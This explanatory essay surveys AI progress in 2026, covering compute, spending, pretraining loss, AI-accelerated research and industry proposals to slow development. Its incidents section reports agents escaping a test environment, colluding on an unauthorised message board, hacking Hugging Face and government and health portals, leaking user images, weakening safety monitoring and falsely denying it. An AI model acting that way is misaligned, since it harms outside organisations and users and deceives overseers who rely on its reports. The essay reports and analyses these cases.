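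Naam had to convert scores on Epoch's index into time horizons to make this comparison, which adds error. Some of the employees' requests may also be impossible for anyone to fulfill, an objection he discusses. But these errors would have to be very large to close a gap of more than thirtyfold. If he is right, capability in practice is still rising, but from a much lower level, and METR's doubling time is a poor guide to when AI will be able to do a researcher's whole job.

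None of these measurements explains why AI has been improving. An exponential and a sigmoid can fit the same seven years of data and give completely different forecasts for the eighth, and adding a few more AI models to the data may not show which is right. Ge and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about their own model. They leave the question of whether there will be another breakthrough as large as reasoning to people who know how the systems are built. Those people can examine how long developers can keep increasing the inputs to progress, such as chips, electricity, data and research.

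## What sustains AI progress in 2026 and what could stop it

Companies improve AI by adding inputs, mainly chips, electricity, data and money, and by finding methods that use them more efficiently. A shortage of any of these could slow progress. AI also does a growing share of the research, which could keep progress going when other inputs run short.

### Computing power

Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation used to train leading models had grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. It estimated that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Three years of growth at that rate from GPT-4's level would bring a leading model's training past 10²⁷ operations.

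Anthropic's recent models apparently used far less computation. According to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 (*Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, 2026), Sam McCandlish, the company's chief architect, wrote in December 2026 that most Claude models of that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations in a single training run, and often far fewer. That is less than five times the estimate for GPT-4, even though some of these models were among the best in the world. Anthropic may therefore still benefit from larger runs.

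The nearer limit may be the total supply of chips, because companies also need them for experiments and serving customers. Chip rental prices usually fall by about 30% a year, but in early 2026 they rose by 30% in four months, as Benjamin Todd noted in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*. He thought this might be a blip, but we would also expect it if AI were becoming useful faster than factories could make chips.

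Stanford's AI100 panel is more pessimistic about scaling, which means building AI with ever more computation and data. The panel credits scaling with the main advances of the past five years but thinks that computation for leading models now costs too much, as Constantin reported. It expects future progress to depend more on better algorithms, smaller models and letting models reason for longer.

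### Money

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned up to about $740 billion in capital spending for 2026, up from about $410 billion in 2025, according to Fortune and Tom's Hardware. Together with Oracle, they had committed more than $3 trillion to future spending by late October, by Bloomberg's count, though this includes leases of up to thirty years and some items unrelated to AI. Alphabet and Meta now spend more cash than their businesses bring in.

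Revenue is growing quickly too. Todd calculated that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, twelve times as much as a year earlier, according to a securities filing that Fortune reported on in November. But in the same filing, Anthropic reported an operating loss for the quarter and about $895 billion in future spending commitments.

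Anthropic does not have to pay all of that at once, and whether it can pay depends mostly on growth. Its revenue rose 47% from the second quarter to the third, down from 144% the quarter before. If revenue kept growing at 47% a quarter, the company would take in $895 billion within two years, but its quarterly revenue would by then be over $350 billion, more than any company has ever had. At 10% a quarter it would take between four and five years, and with no growth it would take thirteen. Anthropic also has to pay its other bills out of the same revenue. So a financial crisis could happen even if customers kept spending more on AI, if their spending grew more slowly than investors had counted on.

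A crash in AI could do damage well beyond the AI companies. Constantin reported the AI100 panel's finding that Nvidia accounted for more than 15% of American stock market gains in 2025, and that investment in data centres and chips had surpassed earlier booms. When the telecommunications boom collapsed in 2001, investors lost fortunes, but the fibre-optic cables remained and later carried much of the internet's traffic. An AI crash would probably also leave most of what the boom had built, although chips become obsolete much faster than cables. Researchers would have less money for experiments, so AI capability might level off for several years.

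### Electricity and data

The International Energy Agency estimated that data centres used about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024, and that their use had been growing by about 12% a year. The world can supply that much, but supplying a great deal of it in one place is harder, because a new power line or grid connection can take longer to build than the data centre. Local opposition is another obstacle. Constantin reported that American voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures in November 2026.

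The AI100 panel also thinks developers are running short of new, high-quality data. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that the public internet held about 300 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of usable text, and that developers training on it would exhaust it between 2026 and 2032.

Developers can make another kind of data themselves. In reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, a model practises tasks such as fixing a program and receives a reward when it succeeds. Anthropic has thousands of these practice environments, according to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). These environments won't run out the way existing text does, but someone has to design each one so that the model can't earn the reward in an unwanted way. Anthropic has evidence that flawed environments contributed to some recent incidents with AI agents.

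### Better algorithms and pretraining loss

*My picture of the present in AI* roughly estimates that better algorithms account for 60% to 80% of AI progress, with the rest coming from more computation and data. Outsiders have had little evidence for such estimates because companies keep their methods secret. In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each published pretraining loss, a measure that helps outsiders assess such estimates.

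In pretraining, the first stage, a model learns to predict the next token in an enormous amount of text. To measure its loss, researchers give it text it has not seen and record the probability it assigned to each token that actually came next. Then

loss = average of −ln(probability of the correct token)

In an example from Raschka (2026), *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, a model predicts the word after "I really like", and the correct word is "chocolate". If the model gives "chocolate" a probability of 50%, its loss on that token is 0.69. If it gives the correct token after that a probability of 25%, its loss there is 1.39, and the average over the two is 1.04. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 100% would have a loss of zero.

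OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's loss figures on 22 November. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), he argues that most other techniques merely harness the intelligence that pretraining produces, so loss is the number to follow. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, while a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. These losses are equivalent to giving every correct token a probability of 37%, 40% and 47%, respectively. Because many tokens are easy to guess, a small change in the average can hide a large change on the hard ones. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss between 0.68 and 0.70, or a probability of about one half.

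Loss has been falling faster. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. This pace can't last long, because it would take a model's loss from 0.76 to zero in less than five years. Loss can't reach zero because no model can predict every choice a programmer makes.

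OpenAI measured the loss shown in the curve on a small sample of its own computer code, so training on more code could lower it without making a model better at anything else. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the curve's shape might be an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thinks this unlikely but possible. He also notes that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which affects loss per token, though the change came too early to explain the drop in 2026.

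Raschka takes the curve as evidence that pretraining has not levelled off, but would like to see it plotted against computation instead of time. That would help to test the AI100 panel's claim about scaling. If OpenAI lowered its loss mainly with much larger training runs, scaling still works but requires much more computation. If it did so with better methods, the panel may be right that scaling is reaching its limits and that better algorithms will become the main source of progress.

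Anthropic's chief science officer followed on 4 December with the company's own curve, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). The curve begins with the first Claude model in 2023 and ends with three unreleased ones. 机器之心 reported that the last of these, from November 2026, has a much lower loss than its predecessors and a clearly higher capability score than Claude Fable 5.2. Each company measures loss with its own code, so outsiders can compare the slopes of the two curves but not their levels.

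### Equal loss, unequal ability

Pretraining loss does not reflect the effects of reinforcement learning. Kaplan showed how much this leaves out by comparing four OpenAI models' losses with their scores on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. The figures come from *Anthropic の研究* (2026), on the Japanese site oaoage.

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
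| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 predict text almost equally well, but o3, which OpenAI made into a reasoning model with reinforcement learning, scores 22 points higher. GPT-4.5, which improved on GPT-4o mainly through more pretraining, scored only 10 points higher than GPT-4o. Similarly, Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 predicted text almost equally well, but their scores rose from 130 to 133 and then 140.

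Mowshowitz concludes from OpenAI's curve that the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from the later stages of training. The people who said in 2024 that pretraining had hit a wall were therefore partly right about OpenAI, but its models kept improving, and pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3.

This also helps explain why Ge and colleagues' forecast failed. OpenAI's figures suggest that pretraining could still improve models more than they assumed, although loss is not the same as what they called base ability.

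### AI's share of the research

Anthropic says it has not reached full recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system would design and train its successor without people. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, since more code is not always better.

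Claude has improved fastest at reaching goals that someone else sets. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up code that trains a small AI system. Claude Opus 4 made the code three times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster.

Research also requires choosing which problems to work on, and this is harder to test. Anthropic found 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken an unhelpful detour, and asked Claude models what they would have done next. Another Claude model, which could see how the work turned out, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time, compared with 51% for the best model of November 2025. Because Anthropic picked moments when its researchers had chosen badly, the result shows that Claude is getting better at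 such choices, but not that it chooses better than people.

A company has an interest in presenting its product as powerful, so outside evidence matters more. METR sent a small team to Anthropic for eleven weeks. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, the team was confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain the speedup, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. The team also saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

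The size of the speed-up is uncertain. METR's main estimate is 1.9-fold, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because it could help competitors, so readers must take the 80% figure largely on trust.

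### How much faster would researchers have to be?

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made researchers much more than twice as fast. Cotra (2026) works through the arithmetic in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She did not take part in METR's assessment or see the redacted evidence.

Progress in AI comes partly from more computation, which AI help does not increase. To double the total, algorithms would have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. But finding better algorithms takes experiments as well as thought. In a simple model where the two matter equally,

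speed of algorithmic progress ∝ √(research labour × computation for experiments)

Doubling the speed of progress with the same computation takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. As researchers use up the easier ideas, they need still more labour to keep up the pace, so Cotra guesses that AI now makes them about ten times as productive. Anthropic's staff informally put the figure at about twelve.

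That would be a very surprising change in half a year. In the spring, Todd had accepted an estimate that AI made researchers 1.6 times as productive, which he thought would make AI progress only about 1.2 times as fast. He also noted that software engineers in an earlier METR study had greatly overestimated how much AI helped them. Either AI became about six times as useful to researchers between the spring and October, or at least one of these estimates is badly wrong.

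In a late-2026 comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist offers an explanation that would need no such leap. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, and nobody credited AI assistance for that. Anthropic's models didn't speed up in 2024, but did by about the same amount in late 2025. Anthropic may have been late to get the same benefit from reinforcement learning. METR agrees that factors other than AI probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025, but thinks AI explains most of it now. According to *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, Anthropic attributed Mythos Preview's large jump in ability to human research.

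Larger training runs or better data could have caused the drop in OpenAI's pretraining loss in 2026 without much help from AI. Late reinforcement learning would not explain the drop, because pretraining loss does not measure its effects.

### Can the loop sustain itself?

Ramez Naam, a technologist and science-fiction writer, accepts that AI is helping to improve AI, and expects very rapid progress by the standards of almost any other technology. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026), he argues against expecting a runaway process in which each generation of AI builds a better one faster than the last. He estimates that the self-improvement loop would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. Ideas get harder to find, keeping up the pace takes exponentially more resources, and developers may need better AI to avoid slowing down.

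A simple version of the arithmetic shows why the strength of the loop matters. Suppose that each point of progress people achieve lets AI add another *r* points, which let it add *r*² more, and so on. Then

total progress = 1 + *r* + *r*² + *r*³ + … = 1 / (1 − *r*), if *r* is less than 1

If *r* reaches 1, the sum grows without limit. A loop five to ten times too weak for that has an *r* between 0.1 and 0.2, so AI's help would add only 11% to 25% to what people achieve.

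Naam published his essay in September, before METR's assessment. If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling of Anthropic's pace, it has raised that pace from 1.2 times the old level to 2 times, and *r* is about 0.4. That is two to four times what Naam's estimate suggests, but still too low for runaway progress. If nostalgebraist is right, *r* is much lower. It could also change over time, since AI that learned to choose research problems well might raise it, while a shortage of chips for experiments might lower it.

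The economist Noah Smith, who published Naam's essay on his blog, doubts that the answer matters much in practice, because he expects AI to surpass people in most or all areas soon even without an intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument assumes that superintelligence will arrive eventually, but not that it will arrive suddenly. Slower self-improvement would mainly give people more time to prepare.

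### If the present method fails

Some researchers, such as Yann LeCun and Gary Marcus, think language models can never match human intelligence and that AI will need a new approach. Scott Alexander replies in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* that finding one would not necessarily take long. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, is nine years old. By Lindy's law, there is a 25% chance of an equally important invention within three years and a 50% chance within nine.

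Alexander also expects that if scaling stopped working, companies would spend a few months trying ideas they already had, find one that worked and carry on at about the old rate. They have less reason to try those ideas while language models are still improving. A new method could take less than the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT, because developers spent most of that time building up to larger systems, and a new method could use existing data centres.

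This is plausible, but the rule that gives a 25% chance of a new method within three years also gives a 75% chance that it will take longer. After 1987, researchers waited 25 years for enough data and computing power to make neural networks succeed. Companies in 2026 have far more of both, but their investors expect quick growth, and a few months of confusion might frighten them. A technical delay could then lead companies to run out of money before the new method is ready.

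In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic accepts that AI progress could stall. Its exponential trends could turn out to be S-curves, perhaps because good research judgement does not come from more data and computation, or because factories and power grids can't keep up. Anthropic considers this unlikely, since every ability it can measure has kept improving along the same curve. But aircraft speed also rose for decades before levelling off after the mid-1960s, so steady improvement so far doesn't rule out a stall.

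### What to look for

Good evidence that AI was levelling off would be several new models, from more than one company, that improved little in either pretraining loss or tests of the finished system, even though their developers had spent much more on them. If the tests included work people find useful, saturated benchmarks could not explain the result. A flat loss curve alone would not be enough, because OpenAI's was nearly flat for almost three years while its models improved.

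The financial signs might come earlier. Companies would cancel data centres, or revenue would grow too slowly to cover their commitments. Rental prices for chips are harder to interpret, since they could fall because customers wanted less AI or because factories had made more chips.

We would need to watch how the pace of improvement changes to tell whether AI is accelerating its own development. If Anthropic's speed-up came from adopting reinforcement learning late, its models should keep improving at about the new rate. If it comes from AI doing more of the research, the rate should keep rising as the models get better, even without faster growth in computation, and other companies with similar models should speed up too. The most direct test would be to give similar research teams the same chips, let only some of them use the newest AI, and compare how much each team improved a model.

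## The AI agent incidents of 2026 and the companies' call to slow down

AI systems became much more capable in 2026 and also caused more trouble. Agents built by leading companies broke into other organisations' computers and went well beyond their instructions. Optimists expect the dangers of a new technology to show up in small accidents before a large one, and they expect people to act on the small accidents in time. These incidents can test both expectations because the harm so far has been small.

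### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills in an environment they were not supposed to leave. The agents got out and hacked Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models. In August, Fortune (2026) reported that they had also hacked four other services, which OpenAI did not name.

METR published its findings in August in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had been exchanging messages on an unauthorised board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored rather than to steal the answers.

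In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), describes the agents as a "fanatically devoted collective" that attacked targets unrelated to its task and whose members sacrificed themselves for the group. He acknowledges that nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that weak safeguards had made the attack foreseeable, according to the Los Angeles Times.

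OpenAI described its response on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It stopped its most advanced models from running in research systems where they could execute code or reach the internet, then let the work resume piece by piece. It paused reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks, and its largest planned run was still on hold when the statement appeared. OpenAI took these steps partly because of the break-in and partly because it had found early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability, the highest in its safety policy.

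The new safeguards include monitoring, which OpenAI estimates uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it covers. When the system finds a likely serious violation, it alerts staff, who are expected to stop the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm.

### Cases that came to light later

On 25 September OpenAI disclosed that it was reviewing several more incidents from the summer. Hours later it paused training of its latest models, for the second time in three months. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that agents gathering information from federal websites had taken actions nobody asked for. In one case they took public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet. In another they obtained data from the Department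 of Education by unexpected means, though all of it was public.

Other cases did more harm. An agent in training reached public chatbot services that should have been off limits, and users' images leaked as a result, according to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic之后OpenAI也呼吁放缓AI发展* (2026). In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurer. The Australian government did not learn of the breach until September, Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

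By mid-October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most from May or June, according to Fortune. Amodei says similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

### Two readings of the same failures

The incidents support the view that AI will show warning signs. In Bostrom's treacherous turn, a badly aligned AI behaves well until nobody can stop it, but these agents misbehaved while people still could, and they left records that investigators could read. The trouble also grew in stages, since most of the 19 cases happened before the attack on Hugging Face. As Eric Schmidt had expected, people noticed the danger and switched off some of the systems.

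Narayanan and Kapoor could add that much of the remedy was ordinary engineering. OpenAI separated risky work from the internet and reduced what each program could access. On this view, the agents had too much access, and a company can fix that without first understanding an AI's aims.

However, a warning helps only the people who receive it. Australian officials did not learn about a breach until September, so they could not act on it in July. If the public had known about the May cases in June, someone might have asked harder questions about OpenAI's tests before the larger attack.

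The other difficulty is that we know only about the failures that somebody caught. Ecologists have a similar problem when they estimate how many fish live in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then catch a second batch and count the marked ones. If each fish is equally easy to catch, then

estimated total = (caught the first time × caught the second time) / caught both times

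Suppose a company looks for misbehaviour in two independent ways. One method finds 20 incidents, the other finds 15, and 10 incidents are on both lists. The estimated total is 20 × 15 / 10 = 30. The two lists contain 25 different incidents, so about five were missed. But suppose agents had hidden another 50 incidents so well that neither method could find them. The lists would be the same, so the estimate would still be 30.

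OpenAI's record in 2026 gives some reason to worry about this. In August the company acknowledged that its earlier monitoring had not covered every training run in which models used tools, so some failures may have gone unnoticed. In October it described two cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so, ABC News reported. OpenAI said this might be "benign" over-persistence, but that it had no satisfying explanation. These agents were also caught, but they came closer than the others to the behaviour Yudkowsky and Soares fear.

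The incidents are good evidence that developers have limited control over what their AI systems try to do, which is a disputed premise of the argument about superintelligence. They are also evidence against the idea that the first badly behaved AI would be clever enough to hide its behaviour. They are much weaker evidence about later systems. More capable agents might fail in ways that are harder to notice, particularly if developers respond to each failure by training out the behaviour that revealed it.

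### Is alignment getting better?

Amodei fears that a swarm with greater abilities but similarly bad aims could take over the entire internet within six to twelve months of his September essay and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. This forecast assumes that alignment does not improve much in the meantime, though some evidence suggests it can.

In August 2026, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues reported in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* that AI agents working as alignment researchers at Anthropic had reduced ten kinds of failure in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced human researchers. If this works on larger models too, the AI progress that creates the danger could also speed up the search for remedies.

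The researchers had to be able to measure each failure, because the agents needed a score to improve. A form of deception that nobody has thought to measure would not be on the list. The models were also small, and a method that works on them may not work on a system like Astra.

Alignment research also requires deciding which ideas deserve attention, and AI is worse at this. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) gave models 92 pairs of safety proposals and asked which proposal in each pair was better. The best model agreed with the experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people and 50% for random guessing. In November, Sarah Wang repeated the test with three newer models. Two scored near chance and one below it, even though AI had become much better at mathematics and programming in the meantime.

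So AI may be able to correct known faults quickly, while people still have to find the unknown ones. That would make time valuable, because people do not get faster when the models do.

### From a petition to a plan

Employees of the AI companies had already asked for more time in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement published in July. Its 1,171 signatories from frontier AI companies include Amodei, Pachocki, Kaplan and Shengjia Zhao, the chief scientist of Meta AI. They worried that AI would soon automate AI research, and that its capabilities would then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control it.

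The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing AI development, because every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. They did not yet ask anyone to slow down. In a personal comment, Leo Gao of OpenAI described a race towards an intelligence explosion, which he compared to a runaway nuclear chain reaction, and wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally".

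Companies soon paused some work on their own. OpenAI did so after the break-in, and at the start of September Anthropic became the second leading company to reveal a temporary pause in some advanced training, according to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026).

OpenAI's leaders then began to argue for a wider slowdown. In early September, Pachocki called for one across the industry, Constantin (2026) reported in *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*. The same day, the company announced that its agents were working 3.1 days for every day a person worked. Curi, Mills and Fried (2026) titled their article about the company's position *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*.

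Amodei published his plan on Saturday 12 September. It has three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, permanent access similar to an employee's, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety promises.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify them.

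Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. Amodei compares these evaluators to the supervisors some regulators place inside banks. Without the evaluators, a rival or a government would have to take a company's word that it had slowed down.

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the other leading companies responded within hours. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right" an hour after the essay appeared, though he had stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed at half past twelve. He had also told Fortune that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, said at seven in the evening that the direction was correct but the details needed work.

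The companies agreed on slowing down but, as Berkowitz pointed out, had not yet agreed on what "slow" meant. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* later reported that Altman had presented employees with three proposals the industry was discussing, and predicted that OpenAI would struggle to get every developer to accept the same one.

### How Amodei changed his mind

Amodei came to favour slowing AI without losing his optimism about it. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he predicted that powerful AI could compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten. He also expected it to help with mental illness and poverty. He had worried about AI's dangers for years, but wrote the essay because he thought most people underestimated how good the results could be.

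His January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, was mostly about the dangers of AI, including AI systems with bad aims, terrorists using AI to make biological weapons, and dictators using it to keep power. Even so, he thought that stopping AI or slowing it substantially was untenable, since others would carry on. He preferred to deny advanced chips to China, which would give democracies a lead they could use to be careful.

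By September he was writing that "we must slow the pace", though he still thought AI could cure most major diseases in five to ten years. He mentioned that his father had died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. He gave two reasons for changing his mind about speed. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and he had seen from the attack on Hugging Face what a swarm of agents could do.

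He also thinks slowing down has become more useful. When others proposed a pause in 2023, he asked what anyone would do with the extra time. Models then were too weak to deceive people or act coherently on their own, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology "by performing experiments on bacteria". The models of 2026 can do both, and researchers can learn from them. He believes one or two more years could greatly reduce the risk.

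This reasoning helps explain why a technological optimist might treat AI as an exception. Andreessen argues that slowing AI leads to deaths because it delays cures. Amodei accepts this, and has personal reasons to feel it, but thinks a short delay is worthwhile if it makes the cures more likely to arrive at all. Whether he is right depends on how much the delay reduces the risk, which he does not estimate.

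Amodei still disagrees with Yudkowsky and Soares. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" (Amodei, 2026). He objects to treating AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, because the chance depends on how people build and govern it. He thinks, in effect, that careful companies can lower the hazard rate while capability rises. Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that nobody yet knows how to lower it enough, and that a company with only one try cannot find out by experiment.

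### Limits based on pretraining loss

A slowdown needs a way to measure each company's progress. On 22 November Pachocki suggested pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. Developers would set common limits based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI to an agreed standard.

For example, suppose the next limit were a loss of 0.72. A company at 0.76 would reach it in about three months if its loss fell as fast as OpenAI's did after February 2026. If its monitoring was not yet good enough, it would have to wait. The limit would slow down only companies whose safety work had fallen behind, and would give them a reason to catch up. It would also apply early, because a company can measure loss before it starts reinforcement learning and long before customers use the model.

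Mowshowitz welcomed the proposal as a good candidate for one of several measures, and thanked OpenAI for publishing figures that could help its competitors. But Pachocki himself acknowledged that companies' losses are hard to compare, and 凤凰网科技 pointed out that outsiders can't verify OpenAI's figures.

Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December. He called loss an excellent research tool but listed three problems with using it as a limit, according to a summary by 凤凰网科技. First, because loss leaves out reinforcement learning, a loss limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was more capable. Second, a developer could easily make its reported loss look worse without weakening the model. Third, companies that could not do more pretraining would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to give models bad aims.

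If Kaplan is right about the third problem, the limit could make AI more dangerous while appearing to work. He would also track how capable the finished model is, how well it could escape monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These are closer to what people fear but harder to measure. For instance, a test of how well a model can escape monitoring is accurate only if the model performs as well as it can.

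On 30 November, OpenAI's Altman and its president, Greg Brockman, made a broader proposal in *People must remain in control of the future*. They want limits on how intelligent superintelligence can become relative to people. The limits would rise as safety methods improved and people became more capable. Companies would need safeguards in place before each step up, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

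Altman and Brockman argue that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were far beyond their understanding. This goes further than the usual worry that an AI will have bad aims. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, reported that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control of its future. But they did not explain how anyone would enforce shared limits on superintelligence, and they gave governments no role in enforcement.

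Amodei's second essay, published the same day, does call for laws that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, and outside evaluators inside each company. The laws would also set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement and to slow the most advanced development more generally.

### Objections to slowing down

#### Competition with China

In response to Amodei's September essay, David Sacks, a technology investor and former Trump official, and others argued that a slowdown would let adversaries catch up. President Trump made a similar point later that month, telling reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was far ahead of China.

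Amodei largely accepts the point. He wrote that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China, because any longer delay would let Chinese projects pull ahead. That limit is hard to reconcile with his hope of gaining one or two years. Sebastian Raschka calculated in December that the best Chinese model anyone could download was about three months behind the best public American ones, while Epoch AI had estimated that such models were six to seven months behind in hacking. Neither figure includes systems that companies keep private. But if the true lead is close to these estimates, American companies could not slow down for a year without an agreement with China or much tighter limits on its chips.

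An agreement is possible. Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in September to share information about AI dangers, and in his second essay Amodei praises a plan for a hotline to report incidents. But sharing information is much easier than accepting a limit, and Berkowitz saw no sign that anyone in China was similarly changing their mind. Chinese leaders might also suspect that an American proposal to slow down was meant to preserve an American lead.

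#### Regulatory capture

Sacks also suspected that the companies wanted rules that would protect them from competitors, which economists call regulatory capture. He dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. He wrote that if they did not, people would know their call to slow down was "just another bid for regulatory capture" or an election-season trick.

The suspicion is reasonable, because a large company can afford expensive monitoring and desks for outside evaluators that a new competitor might not. Companies facing angry voters and politicians may also prefer rules they helped write. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, noted that American legislation had largely stalled but could move once Democrats took Congress in January.

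Both companies have since done some of what Sacks asked. OpenAI paused training again two weeks later and says it lost ground to competitors as a result. Anthropic began working with outside evaluators and postponed its next large training run. These sacrifices are evidence that the companies are sincere, but they are small compared with what the companies stand to earn. A self-interested company can still be right about the danger, so the evidence from METR and other outsiders matters more than anyone's motives.

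#### Who should decide?

The heads of four companies endorsed a slowdown in nine hours, without any vote or public inquiry. People who welcomed the result might still object to leaving the decision with them, because the same executives could agree to speed up again. This problem is especially clear in OpenAI's proposal, which would have companies decide among themselves how much more intelligent than people an AI may be.

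Amodei writes that society must have a say and that slowing down would give it time to deliberate. He also admits that some coordination between companies faces legal difficulties and would need government support. Competition laws generally forbid rivals from agreeing to hold back their products, and for good reason. A law would solve this problem and give the decision more legitimacy, but the government would need enough expertise to set sensible limits. Narayanan and Kapoor would worry that a few licensed companies would end up with most of the power.

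### Has AI progress slowed down?

By early December the companies had stopped or postponed several pieces of work.

| When | Company | What it stopped or postponed | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| July and August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its newest models | Two weeks |
| August | OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Still on hold on 18 August |
| By early September | Anthropic | Some advanced training | Temporary |
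| Late September | OpenAI | Training of its latest models | Until it had more safeguards |
| November | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, until January |

Anthropic's delay differs from the others because no incident forced it. Amodei said the company wanted time to improve the new model's alignment and protect it from theft (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to help improve later ones.

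These measures have not produced a visible slowdown. In mid-August, within weeks of the first pause, experiments per researcher at OpenAI reached their highest level since the company began counting in January 2025, according to Fortune (2026). The loss curve that Pachocki published includes an unreleased model from November, so the September pause had ended or become partial by then. 机器之心 reported that Anthropic also had an unreleased model in November that was clearly better than anything it sold, and METR estimated that month that the company's pace had roughly doubled.

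Progress might have been even faster without the pauses, but nobody can observe what would have happened. The training that Anthropic postponed would not have produced a finished model by December, so the effect of postponing it could become visible only in 2027.

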